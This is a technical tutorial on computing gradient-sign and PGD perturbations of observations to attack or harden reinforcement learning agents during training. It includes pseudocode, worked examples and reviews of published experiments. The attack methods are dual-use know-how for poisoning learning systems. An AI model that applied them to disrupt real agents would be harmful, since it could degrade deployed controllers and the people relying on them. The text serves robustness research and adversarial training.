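# Generating adversarial observations against reinforcement learning agents during training

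## Learning agents, their observations and who perturbs them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. The agent acts only on observations of the world, such as camera images, sensor readings or the pixels of a game screen. In early 2017 two groups of researchers reported that small computed changes to those pixels could make trained game-playing agents choose the wrong action, much as such changes fool image classifiers. *The Faults in Our π*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) surveys the attacks that followed, most of which target agents that have finished learning.

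Attacking an agent that is still learning differs from attacking a trained one. The agent's policy changes with each update and may be poor at first, and the agent learns from the altered observations. A developer may attack an agent during training to help it withstand such alterations later, or to test whether an outsider could disrupt the training.

### A small game

Suppose a ball falls through a grid, one row per step, drifting one column to the left or right as it goes. A paddle sits on the bottom row. At each step the agent picks one of three actions: left, stay or right. When the ball reaches the bottom, the agent gets a reward of +1 if the paddle is under it and −1 if not, and the episode ends. All earlier rewards are 0.

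The state of the game at one moment consists of the positions of the ball and paddle and the direction the ball is moving. The observation is what the agent receives, here an image of the screen. A single image doesn't show the ball's direction, so the observation differs from the state even when no one has perturbed it.

What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

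G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a catch on the third action from now gives a return of 0.81, and a catch on the sixth gives 0.59. Discounting by γ can be read as assuming a chance of 1 − γ that the game stops at the next step, as Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions from observations. The action value Q(x, a) is the agent's expected return if it takes action a after observing x and then follows its policy. When the ball is one step from the bottom and about to land just right of the paddle, "right" has a value of +1 and the other two actions have a value of −1.

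### How a deep Q-network learns

Q-learning estimates these values from experience. Each step gives a transition: observation x, action a, reward r, next observation x′. The algorithm then moves the old estimate part of the way towards a target:

target = r + γ · max Q(x′, a′), taking the best action a′ at x′

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + η · [target − Q(x, a)]

Here η is the step size. Suppose the estimate for "right" is 0.2, the reward is 0, and the best action at the next observation has an estimate of 1.0. The target is 0.9, and with η = 0.1 the estimate rises to 0.27. At the end of an episode the target is just r. At every other step the target depends on the estimates at the next observation x′, so an error in those estimates can also affect the estimate at x.

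A table of values works for a tiny grid but not for video. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN). The DQN learned seven Atari games from screen images, without access to the emulator's internal state. It beat earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared gap between the target and Q(x, a).

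Mnih and colleagues reduced each screen to 84 × 84 grey pixels and gave the network the last four frames as a stack, which shows movement that a single frame cannot. The input is therefore 28,224 numbers, and an attacker can perturb each one. A frame altered once, before it enters the stack, remains in the input for four successive decisions. An attacker who instead recomputes the perturbation to the whole stack at every decision has more freedom, but gives the agent several versions of the same past frame.

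The replay buffer stores past transitions. The agent of Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million and trained on random batches of 32, which reuses data and avoids training on runs of similar neighbouring frames. One altered observation can appear in two transitions, as the x′ of one and the x of the next, and the network may train on it long after the attacker has stopped. But the buffer also holds many clean transitions, which dilute the effect of the altered ones.

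A 2015 version of the method added the target network. Without it, the same weights produce both the estimate and its target, so every update also moves the target, and learning can become unstable. *Reinforcement Learning* describes computing the targets from a frozen copy of the network that is refreshed at intervals. An attacker therefore has to consider both the current network, which picks the actions, and the frozen copy, which sets the targets.

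### Exploration, and agents with two networks

An agent that always took the greedy action, the one with the highest current estimate, might never discover a better one. The common remedy is the epsilon-greedy policy, under which the agent picks uniformly among all actions with probability e, the exploration rate, and otherwise takes the greedy action. (Many papers write ε for this probability, but the attack literature also uses ε for the size of a perturbation.) With three actions and e = 0.1, the agent takes the greedy action about 93% of the time.

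Under this rule, the size of the lead does not affect how likely each action is to be chosen. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* with two actions and e = 0.1, estimates of 4.90 and 5.10 give the second action a 95% chance. Shifting each estimate by 0.15, to 5.05 and 4.95, cuts that chance to 5%. Under Boltzmann exploration, a smoother rule that weights actions by their estimates, the same shift lowers it only from 55% to 48%. So when estimates are nearly tied under the first rule, an attacker who can move them very slightly can largely control which action the agent takes.

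The exploration rate normally falls during training. For Atari games, Mnih and colleagues lowered it linearly from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and held it there for the remaining nine million. *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) uses an exponential schedule for a pole-balancing task, 0.9999^t, which falls to about 0.37 at t = 10,000 and 0.05 at t = 30,000. At frame 500,000 of the Atari schedule, the rate is still 0.55, so more than half of the agent's actions are random and no change to the observation can affect them. The rest depend on value estimates that may still be poor. "Current policy" means the agent's behaviour at any such moment, however far it is from optimal.

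Actor-critic methods train two functions together, rather than deriving the policy from action values. The actor is the policy and outputs either a probability for each action or, in robot control, a continuous quantity such as a torque. The critic estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state or, in some algorithms, only the value of the state. Training makes actions more likely when they turn out better than the critic's estimate and less likely when they turn out worse. An attacker can target the actor's choice of action or use the critic to estimate which action would be worst.

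### What counts as an adversarial observation

An adversarial observation is a true observation x plus a small change δ that someone computes to alter what the agent does or learns. Usually, no component of x may change by more than a perturbation budget ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.01 lets each pixel change by about two and a half of its 255 grey steps. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) defines the attacker's task as finding the permitted change that moves the network's output furthest from its output on x. The search method that needs the least computation is a gradient-sign attack, which moves every component by ε in whichever direction raises a chosen loss.

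Kos and Song attacked actor-critic agents during training on the game Pong. Changes computed from the sign of the gradient hurt performance far more than random noise did, according to Behzadan and Munir's summary of the experiments.

An attacker can also interfere with more than the agent's observations. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) classifies attacks by whether they target the state, the action, the model or the reward. For a learning agent, these attacks differ in how they affect the transitions it stores.

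| What the attacker changes | In the catching game | What the replay buffer then holds |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Some pixels shift; the ball falls as before | A false picture, with the true reward for the agent's move |
| Reward | A catch pays −1 | A true picture, with a false reward |
| Action | The agent picks "right" and the paddle goes left | The agent's choice, with the outcome of another move |
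| Dynamics | A gust changes the ball's drift | A true record of a different game |

Only the first row is an attack on observations. Many papers call this a "state perturbation" and write it as s + δ, which is confusing because the state, including the ball's position, has not changed.

Schott and colleagues point out that a changed observation affects the rest of an episode only if it changes the agent's decision at that step, whereas a change to the dynamics affects everything afterwards. This is true of an agent that has finished training. If the agent is still learning, the changed observation can also enter the replay buffer and distort the agent's estimates, even if it did not change the decision.

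### Two times and two purposes

An attack on an agent's observations during training can affect the agent even after the attack stops, because the agent is still learning from those observations. In a test-time attack, the agent's weights are fixed, so it plays as well as before once the attack stops.

Training-time attacks serve two purposes. In adversarial training, a developer perturbs the agent's observations so that it learns to perform well despite the perturbations. In a poisoning attack, someone perturbs them so that it learns the wrong thing. The computation can be the same in both cases, and the outcome may depend on how often the perturbations are applied. Behzadan and Munir describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which they trained DQN agents on Pong and Breakout until performance was at or near its peak, then applied gradient-sign perturbations to each observation with a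 fixed probability. At probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, the agents got worse for a while, recovered, and afterwards played almost as well under constant test-time attack as unperturbed agents did. At 0.8 and 1.0, they never recovered. Because these agents had already learned to play, the experiment doesn't show what probability an untrained agent can tolerate.

Too large a budget poses a similar danger. Schott and colleagues warn that training an agent to cope with an extremely wide range of perturbations drives it towards a uniform policy, which gives every action the same probability. In the catching game, a budget large enough to erase the ball would leave the agent nothing to learn from the picture.

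### What the attacker knows and controls

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the agent's network, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it. Developers who harden their own agent always have this access. The weights change during training, so developers have to compute each perturbation from a recent copy of the network.

In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the agent's weights. Attackers usually train a replica, compute perturbations against it, and hope that they transfer to the target. They often do; Behzadan and Munir found that more than 70% of perturbations transferred from one DQN to another. Huang and colleagues showed, on agents that had finished training, that transfer is weaker when the attacker does not know the target's training algorithm and settings.

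A "black-box" attacker can still know a lot about its target. In Behzadan and Munir's training-time attack, the attacker never sees the weights but knows the reward function, the learning algorithm and the network's architecture, and has full access to the training environment. An outsider would rarely have all of that, so the significance of a claim that a black-box attacker corrupted an agent depends on what the attacker was allowed to know.

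Attackers differ in what they can alter as well as in what they know. The typical attacker sits between the environment and the agent and can alter each observation before the agent acts on it. Besides ε, there may be limits on how many pixels the attacker can change per frame or how often it can change a frame. Altering rewards or writing directly into the replay buffer requires further access. Han and colleagues, in work that Behzadan and Munir review, flipped the sign of up to 5% of the rewards at each training step, which slowed the agent's learning but did not prevent it.

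### The choices, in order

Someone who sets out to perturb a learning agent has five things to settle, roughly in this order.

1. The loss, meaning the number that the perturbation should raise or lower. It might measure how unlikely the agent's present choice becomes, how likely some particular other action becomes, or how far a training target moves.
2. Where the "right" or "wrong" action in that loss comes from. Taking the agent's greedy action as the right one is easy, but if the agent prefers "left" while the ball is landing on the right, pushing it off "left" does it a favour. A critic or a separately trained policy can supply the action instead.
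3. The timing, which covers both the stage of training at which the attack begins and the steps that it touches.
4. The data that the agent stores. Suppose it sees x + δ, moves left and misses. The buffer can pair that move with the false picture or with the true one. The false picture teaches it what to do under attack; the true one teaches it about the ordinary game.
5. The checks. At a minimum these compare the attack with random noise of the same size, and test the agent afterwards on both clean and perturbed observations.

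## Computing a gradient-sign perturbation against an epsilon-greedy policy

The gradient-sign attack comes from image classification. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and derived it from a model that computes a weighted sum of its inputs.

### From a weighted sum to a network

Suppose a model computes the score w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and an attacker may change each component of x by at most ε. A change δ adds w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ to the score. Each term is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, so the best perturbation is

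δ = ε · sign(w)

and it raises the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

That increase grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than ε. The Atari network has 28,224 inputs. If every weight were 0.1 or −0.1, an ε of 0.001 would raise the score by 2.8. If the attacker picked the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel and the score would typically move by 0.017, 168 times less.

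A neural network isn't a weighted sum, but close to any given input it behaves roughly like one, with the gradient in place of the weights. For a loss J,

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + ∇ₓJ · δ

and the same argument gives

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, which the attack leaves unchanged.

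On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues got one network to misclassify 89.4% of the perturbed images. They attributed this to networks being too close to linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts that explanation, finding that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie on different linear pieces of the network and that the network bends more along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The attack still works, but the bending is a reason to take several small steps instead of one large one.

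### The greedy action as the label

For a classifier, J is larger when the network assigns the correct label a lower probability. An agent has no correct label, since nobody has marked the right action for each screen. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) instead used the action that the policy ranked highest. They stated that this assumes the policy performs well, which is often not the case early in training.

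Research on classifiers had already moved away from true labels for a different reason. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a network on FGSM images made with the true labels and found that it then classified perturbed images more accurately than clean ones. They believe the one-step perturbation is so predictable that the network learned to identify the label from it. The effect disappeared when they made the perturbations without the true label, so they recommended using the network's top prediction instead, which for a DQN is the greedy action.

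### Why the policy itself has no usable gradient

With |A| actions, an epsilon-greedy policy gives the greedy action a probability of 1 − e + e/|A| and every other action e/|A|. An attacker wants to lower the greedy action's probability by changing the observation x slightly. But x only affects which action is greedy, so the probabilities stay constant until the two highest action values tie, and then they jump. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist. Since sign(0) = 0, FGSM returns the observation unchanged, and a program can do this without raising an error.

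Huang and colleagues met the problem in its purest form, a trained DQN with no exploration at all. Their repair was to turn the Q-values into smooth probabilities with a softmax:

p(a | x) = exp(Q(x, a)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(x, b)/T)

J(x) = −log p(a* | x)

Here a* is the greedy action at the clean observation, and T is a temperature, which they set to 1. The softmax stands in for the policy only when computing the gradient, and the agent still chooses its actions epsilon-greedily.

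With T = 1, the gradient of this loss is

∇ₓJ = Σ_b p(b | x) · [∇ₓQ(x, b) − ∇ₓQ(x, a*)]

The perturbation raises the other actions' values relative to that of a*, giving the most weight to the actions whose values are closest to it. A lower temperature concentrates the weight on the closest action, and a higher one spreads it over all of them. With only two actions, the temperature doesn't affect the gradient's signs.

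T = 1 suits agents whose Q-values are close together. DQNs for Atari usually clip rewards to between −1 and +1, which keeps the Q-values small. If the greedy action's Q-value exceeds the others by more than about 17, its softmax probability rounds to 1 in single-precision arithmetic, and the computed gradient becomes unreliable or vanishes. The attacker can then raise T, or drop the softmax and use the highest Q-value among the other actions minus the Q-value of a* as the loss.

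### A worked example

Shrink the observation in the catching game to two numbers, (0.5, 0.5), and let each action's value be a weighted sum of them.

| Action | Weights | Value at (0.5, 0.5) | Softmax probability | Value at (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (1.0, 0.2) | 0.60 | 0.3674 | 0.68 |
| Right | (0.4, 0.9) | 0.65 | 0.3863 | 0.60 |
| Stay | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.20 | 0.2463 | 0.18 |

The greedy action is "right". The gradient of the loss is the average of the three weight vectors, weighted by the softmax probabilities, minus the weights for "right":

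first component: 0.3674 · 1.0 + 0.3863 · 0.4 + 0.2463 · 0.1 − 0.4 ≈ 0.147

second component: 0.3674 · 0.2 + 0.3863 · 0.9 + 0.2463 · 0.3 − 0.9 ≈ −0.405

FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, (+1, −1). With ε = 0.1, the observation becomes (0.6, 0.4). "Left" now scores higher than "right", 0.68 to 0.60, so the agent goes left. The loss rises from 0.951 to 1.008, close to the linear approximation of 1.006.

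A smaller budget would have been enough. Each unit of ε raises the value of "left" by 0.8 and lowers that of "right" by 0.5, so the gap of 0.05 closes at ε = 0.05/1.3, or about 0.038. When values are linear, this threshold is the gap between the two actions' values divided by the sum of the absolute differences between their weights.

A targeted attack uses the loss −log p(b | x), where b is the action the attacker wants, and subtracts ε · sign(∇ₓJ) instead of adding it. It can't always succeed. For example, "right" has a larger weight than "stay" on both components, so as long as the inputs lie between 0 and 1, no perturbation of any size can give "stay" a higher score than "right".

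### The steps in order

```
function perturb(x, Q, ε):
    a* ← the action with the highest Q(x, a)
    J  ← −log softmax(Q(x, ·))[a*]
    g  ← gradient of J with respect to x
    x̃  ← x + ε · sign(g)
    return x̃, clipped to the valid range of inputs

at each step of training:
    x̃ ← perturb(x, current Q, ε)
    with probability e:  a ← a random action
    otherwise:           a ← the action with the highest Q(x̃, a)
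    take action a
```

The backward pass that produces g usually also computes gradients for the weights. The program must discard these gradients, or they can end up in the agent's next update.

*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) follows the same order in its training loop, with the perturbation coming before the choice between a random action and a deliberate one. Its deep-network runs, however, use random search instead of the gradient. The paper also writes the exploration rate as η, so symbols may differ between papers.

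### Several small steps instead of one

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the gradient-sign step and recomputes the gradient each time:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π[xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xᵏ))]

Here α is the step size, and Π clips each component to within ε of the clean observation. The label a* stays the same at every step. For DQNs, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) uses K steps of size ε/K, which together cannot move any component by more than ε.

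In the worked example, four steps of 0.025 lead to the same point as before, (0.6, 0.4), because the signs of the gradient never change. After the first step, "right" still leads by 0.6375 to 0.62, but after the second, "left" leads by 0.64 to 0.625. An attacker could stop there, having used half the budget. The attack in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) stops when the action switches, because the attacker has one budget for the whole episode and saves the remainder for later time steps.

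In a deep network, the gradient's signs can change as the input moves, and projected gradient descent (PGD) then finds perturbations that a single step misses. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses for each image were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find perturbations with much higher loss than PGD does, though their experiments can't rule out rare exceptions.

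A random start is optional with the loss above, but some losses need one. If J measures how far the perturbed policy has moved from the clean policy, J is smallest at the clean observation, and its gradient there is zero. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* adds random noise to each step to move off that point.

The difference between one step and several matters most when a developer tests whether hardening has worked. Kurakin and colleagues trained an image classifier on one-step perturbations. At their largest budget, it correctly classified 73.9% of one-step images but only 1.5% of images perturbed with the iterated version of the same attack. A developer who trained and tested with FGSM alone would have thought the network was robust. PGD has since become the standard benchmark attack, as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open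 Foundation Models* (2025) describes.

In *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019) applied four-step PGD with ε = 0.004 to DQNs trained without attacks. The average score fell from 20.2 to −20.7 on Pong, where the worst possible score is −21, and from 33 to 0 on Freeway.

Each PGD step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, but training time may not grow in proportion. When the 2020 robustness work used ten such steps in training robot-control agents, total training time grew by much less than a factor of ten, since in many environments the simulator took most of the time.

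A faster option is to compute one perturbation in advance and add it to every frame. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) used this approach to cut the time per step to about 0.027 milliseconds, from 1.8 for earlier attacks. *CIVA* (2026) describes a version that learns the shared perturbation from a buffer of clean observations by projected gradient-sign steps. Both attacks target an agent that has finished training. If the agent is still learning, its network changes and the perturbation becomes outdated, so the attacker has to keep recomputing it.

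### How exploration weakens the attack

A perturbation can affect only the steps on which the agent isn't exploring. In the worked example, with e = 0.1 and three actions, the probability of "right" falls from 0.933 to 0.033. In general, it falls from 1 − e + e/|A| to e/|A|, a difference of 1 − e.

| Exploration rate e | Probability of "right", clean | Probability of "right", attacked |
|---|---|---|
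| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.55 | 0.633 | 0.183 |
| 0.1 | 0.933 | 0.033 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Epsilon averages 0.55 over the first million frames of the Atari schedule, so even an attack that changed the greedy action every time could affect only 45% of the agent's decisions during that period. Afterwards it could affect 90%.

The attack in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) relies on the agent taking the action the perturbation induces more often as random actions become rarer. As a possible defence, Behzadan and Munir suggested that an agent could raise its exploration rate again when its performance drops.

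The same experiments suggest that FGSM becomes slightly less effective as the agent learns. At intervals during training on Pong, they applied FGSM to 100 observations from the agent's memory to try to induce a randomly chosen action other than the best one. With a fixed budget, the success rate fell by about one percent for every 100,000 observations. The paper gives no cause. One possibility is that the gaps between the agent's values widen as it learns. Over the roughly 1.5 million observations of a normal training run, the decline is far smaller than the gain from falling exploration, so the attacker's influence over behaviour still grows.

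A developer who controls the agent's random numbers could skip the gradient computation on exploring steps without changing what the agent does. But if the agent stores the observations it saw, the buffer would pair every exploratory action with a clean observation and every greedy action with a perturbed one, and the network might learn this pattern.

### The 2017 experiments on trained agents

Huang and colleagues tested this method on four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They compared DQN with A3C and TRPO, two algorithms that train a network to output action probabilities directly. For each game and algorithm they trained five policies from different random starting weights, kept at most three that scored within 80% of the best, and averaged the returns over ten runs. The attack relies on the policy's top-ranked action being a good one, and dropping the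 weak policies made this more likely.

They also varied which measure of the perturbation's size the budget limits. Each limit equals the size, by that measure, of a perturbation that changes every input by ε.

| Limit | Best perturbation | Allowance for 28,224 inputs at ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any input (ℓ∞) | Change every input by ε | 0.001 per input |
| Euclidean length (ℓ2) | Move along the gradient itself | A length of 0.168 |
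| Sum of all changes (ℓ1) | Change the most influential inputs as far as they go | 28.2 in total, or about 28 inputs from black to white |

Policies from all three algorithms lost much of their performance under small perturbations. Those trained with DQN were the most vulnerable, especially to the ℓ∞ attack on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 often cut the return by half or more. For the same ε, the ℓ1 attack did the most damage, but its changes are easy to see. In one Pong frame, the best ℓ1 perturbation added a fake ball below the real one.

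Perturbations computed on another policy did less damage, especially when that policy was trained with a different algorithm. Even then, performance fell significantly in most games, particularly at larger ε. For most games and algorithms, however, the ℓ1 attack worked almost as well across algorithms as it did with full access.

In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) used the same loss to compare FGSM with random noise against a trained A3C agent on Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel had little effect and noise of up to 0.05 did severe damage, while FGSM succeeded at 0.001.

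### Frame stacks

Someone attacking an Atari agent has to decide which of the four stacked frames to perturb. Fischer and colleagues perturbed the whole stack because it was more efficient and they mainly wanted to test defences, but they acknowledged that attacking single frames fits the setting better. Tekgul and colleagues object to whole-stack attacks because the agent may already have the three older frames in memory by the time an outside attacker computes the perturbation.

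To attack only the newest frame, the program computes the gradient as usual and sets the older frames' part to zero. That leaves 7,056 inputs, a quarter of the total. If the weights are similar in size across frames, the linear estimate of one perturbation's effect also falls to about a quarter.

The older frames in the agent's stack may already carry earlier perturbations, so the attacker needs both a clean and an altered version of the stack. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* uses the clean version to evaluate the actions and the altered version to compute the perturbation. If the attacker also uses the altered version to identify the greedy action, the attack can reverse its earlier effect. For example, if earlier perturbations have switched the agent from "right" to "left", an attacker who treats "left" as the greedy action will push the agent away from it,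 possibly back to "right".

### Valid values and rounding

A pixel can't be darker than black, so the program must clip the perturbed observation to the valid range. On a game screen with a large black background, clipping cancels every change that would have darkened the background. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes clipping as an option in the attack library CleverHans, so users have to turn it on.

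For other kinds of input, the right limits depend on the environment. The policy-smoothing work clipped its perturbations in Mountain Car, whose simulator artificially caps the car's speed, but not in the pole-balancing task CartPole. Units also need checking, because Kurakin and colleagues give ε on a scale from 0 to 255, where an ε of 1 equals about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Rounding pixels to 8-bit values can erase a small perturbation. One grey level is 1/255, or about 0.0039, and rounding removes any change smaller than half of that. The budget of 0.001 that halved returns in the 2017 experiments is below this threshold, so it works only if the attacker can alter the pixel values after they are converted from 8-bit form. Many DQN implementations store frames in the replay buffer as 8-bit integers to save memory. With such a buffer and ε = 0.001, the agent would act on perturbed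 observations and then learn from clean ones.

### The online network or the target network

To change the agent's next action, the attacker should compute the gradient through the online network, which picks that action. The target network is an older copy and may rank the actions differently when their Q-values are nearly tied. In Fischer and colleagues' set-up, the copy could be up to 2,000 frames old, and they always computed their perturbations from whichever network was exploring. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, note that this attacker needs the Q-network's current weights at every step but doesn't need to know the rewards, the game's dynamics or the exploration method.

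The target network is the right choice instead if the goal is to change the training target r + γ · max Q(x′, a′). In their earlier attack on Pong, Behzadan and Munir used a replica of the target network to compute the perturbation to each next observation, so that the attacker's chosen action would appear best for that observation.

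## Why the attack misfires when the current policy is sub-optimal

A gradient-sign attack steers an agent away from its greedy action. This hurts the agent only if the greedy action was good, and early in training it often isn't.

In the worked example, the attack switched the agent from "right" to "left". The network had estimated their values at 0.65 and 0.60, but the harm depends on their true values, meaning the returns that the agent would actually get. Suppose these are 0 for "left", 1 for "right" and 0.2 for "stay". With e = 0.1, the agent's expected value before the attack is

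0.933 · 1 + 0.033 · 0 + 0.033 · 0.2 ≈ 0.94

After the attack, the agent chooses "left" with probability 0.933, and the expected value falls to 0.04. If the true values of "left" and "right" are swapped, the same perturbation raises the expected value from 0.04 to 0.94.

| True values of left, right, stay | Expected value, clean | Expected value, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
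| 1, 0, 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| 0.2, 0, 1 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

In the last row, the agent gains even though the attack doesn't lead it to the best action. All three attacks succeeded by a common definition. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (2022), for example, counts an attack as successful if it changes the policy's action.

Later work has kept the assumption of Huang and colleagues that the policy performs well. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing policies, describes the attacker as making up for the missing labels with a stronger assumption, that the attacked policy is optimal. This is reasonable for a well-trained agent. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems*, made the same assumption about a DQN that manages the engine and battery of an electric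 delivery van. Their attack made the van burn 2.65 litres of fuel on a trip that needed none.

### How often the greedy action has to be right

A rough calculation shows how good a policy must be before the attack does harm. It is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose that one of n actions is optimal and that the greedy action is the optimal one with probability p. Suppose also that the attack always succeeds and leaves the agent with one of the other n − 1 actions at random. The agent then takes the optimal action only if its greedy action was wrong and the random replacement happens to be right:

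chance of the optimal action under attack = (1 − p)/(n − 1)

This is lower than p only if 1 − p < p(n − 1), which simplifies to p > 1/n. The size of the drop is

p − (1 − p)/(n − 1) = (np − 1)/(n − 1)

Suppose an agent has three actions, and its policy prefers the best one with probability p. If the attack makes the agent take one of the other two actions at random, its chance of taking the best action falls from 0.9 to 0.05 or from 0.5 to 0.25, but rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The attack therefore helps the agent whenever p is below 1/3. If the agent also explores by taking a random action with probability e, these changes are multiplied by 1 − e, but the threshold stays at 1/3.

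The threshold 1/n is the success rate of guessing blindly among n actions, and an untrained network performs at that level. *Counteractive RL* (Korkmaz, 2026) proves that under random initial weights, every action is equally likely to have the lowest estimated value. By the same symmetry, every action is equally likely to have the highest. An attack on such a network therefore replaces one arbitrary action with another, which on average has no effect.

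By this calculation, the attack does harm on average once the agent plays slightly better than chance. This estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker, because the replacement action isn't random. The gradient gives most weight to the actions whose values are closest to the greedy one, so the agent usually ends up with its second choice. Let c be the chance that the second choice is optimal when the greedy action is not. The attack then does harm on average only if p > c/(1 + c). If c is 0.5, the greedy action has to be optimal more than a third of the time, however many actions there are. With random replacement, the threshold in a game with 18 actions would be about 6%.

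Other assumptions fail too:

- **The value of p varies between observations.** An agent that has learned to go left on every screen is always right when the ball lands on the left and always wrong when it lands on the right. The attack hurts it on the first kind of screen and can only help it on the second.
- **Attacks don't succeed equally often everywhere.** They succeed most easily where two values are nearly tied. The agent is more likely to be wrong there, or the choice may hardly matter.
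- **Some actions are duplicates.** Kos and Song checked the six actions in Pong by hand and found only three distinct effects: up, down and nothing. A switch between duplicates changes the action and leaves the game as it was.
- **The calculation covers a single decision.** An agent can often recover from one bad move, whereas an attack on every frame also spoils the recovery.

### Four separate troubles

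Besides a wrong label, three other problems can cause an attack during training to have little effect, and each needs a different remedy.

| Trouble | What goes wrong | What a developer would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The greedy action was bad, so leaving it helps | The action changes, but the return stays level or rises |
| Unreliable critic | The action with the lowest estimate isn't really the worst | Steering the agent to it does no more harm than a random action |
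| Dilution by exploration | Random actions hide the attack's effect | The attack does far more damage with exploration switched off |
| Policy change | The perturbation was made for an older network | It works on the saved copy but not on the current network |

PGD is more reliable than FGSM at finding a perturbation that moves the agent off its greedy action, so when that action is bad, PGD also helps the agent more reliably. The attacker needs a better source for the label, because a stronger optimiser doesn't correct a wrong one.

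An attack can instead aim at the action with the lowest estimated value. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) recommend this in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* because making the best action less likely doesn't necessarily make the worst one more likely. But the lowest estimate usually comes from the same training as the highest, so they assume that the agent has trained long enough for its estimates to be close to optimal. A network can also rank the best action correctly but have the rest in the wrong order, and the attack then targets the wrong action.

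Korkmaz argues that for much of training the network behaves like a random function on new experiences. The action with the lowest estimated value is then more or less random. Korkmaz makes agents take that action deliberately to speed up their learning, and reports a 248% improvement over the baseline algorithm on an Atari benchmark that limits how much experience the agent gets.

The reason is that a low estimate leaves more room for correction. The estimates in the worked example are 0.60, 0.65 and 0.20. If the reward is 0 and the best estimate at the next observation is still 0.65, then with γ = 0.9 the target is 0.585. The estimate for "stay" is too low by 0.385, while the average over all three actions is too low by only 0.102. By Korkmaz's theorem, the lowest-valued action keeps this advantage, up to small error terms, as long as it earns about the same immediate reward as a random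 one and the best estimate changes little from one state to the next. Once the network has learned which actions lose reward, the first condition fails and the lowest-valued action becomes a sensible target for an attacker.

Random exploration shrinks the attack's effect but doesn't reverse it. With three actions, p = 0.5 and e = 0.55, a fully successful attack lowers the chance of the optimal action by 0.11, compared with 0.25 if the agent never explored. A developer who looks only at training scores could mistake this smaller drop for robustness.

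Exploration may stop diluting the attack well before the policy is good. Fischer and colleagues reduced the exploration rate e to 0 within the first 200,000 of 4 million frames, or 5%. An attacker who waits only for exploration to fade may still face an agent whose greedy actions are often wrong.

The policy can change after the perturbation is computed. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how quickly this happens by comparing the greedy actions of the current network with those of a copy one update older, on observations from the replay buffer. In a typical DQN run on Atari, a single update changed the greedy action in about 10% of states. More than 50 practitioners were asked how many updates such a change would take, and their median answer was 1,000. The rate was highest early in learning, but in Pong it was still about 5% per update after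 the agent had stopped improving.

If these changes were independent and never reversed, ten updates would change the greedy action in 65% of states, but the real figure must be lower because some actions switch back. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how the network's outputs also change for states outside the latest training batch. An attacker therefore can't assume that a perturbation still works just because the network hasn't trained on that observation since.

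A developer who computes each perturbation from the current weights, just before the agent acts, avoids the problem. The problem affects an attacker who works from a replica or from the target network. In one of the agents that Schaul and colleagues studied, the target network could be 120,000 frames, or 7,500 updates, out of date. Perturbed observations in the replay buffer are also affected, because the network may train on them long after it has changed.

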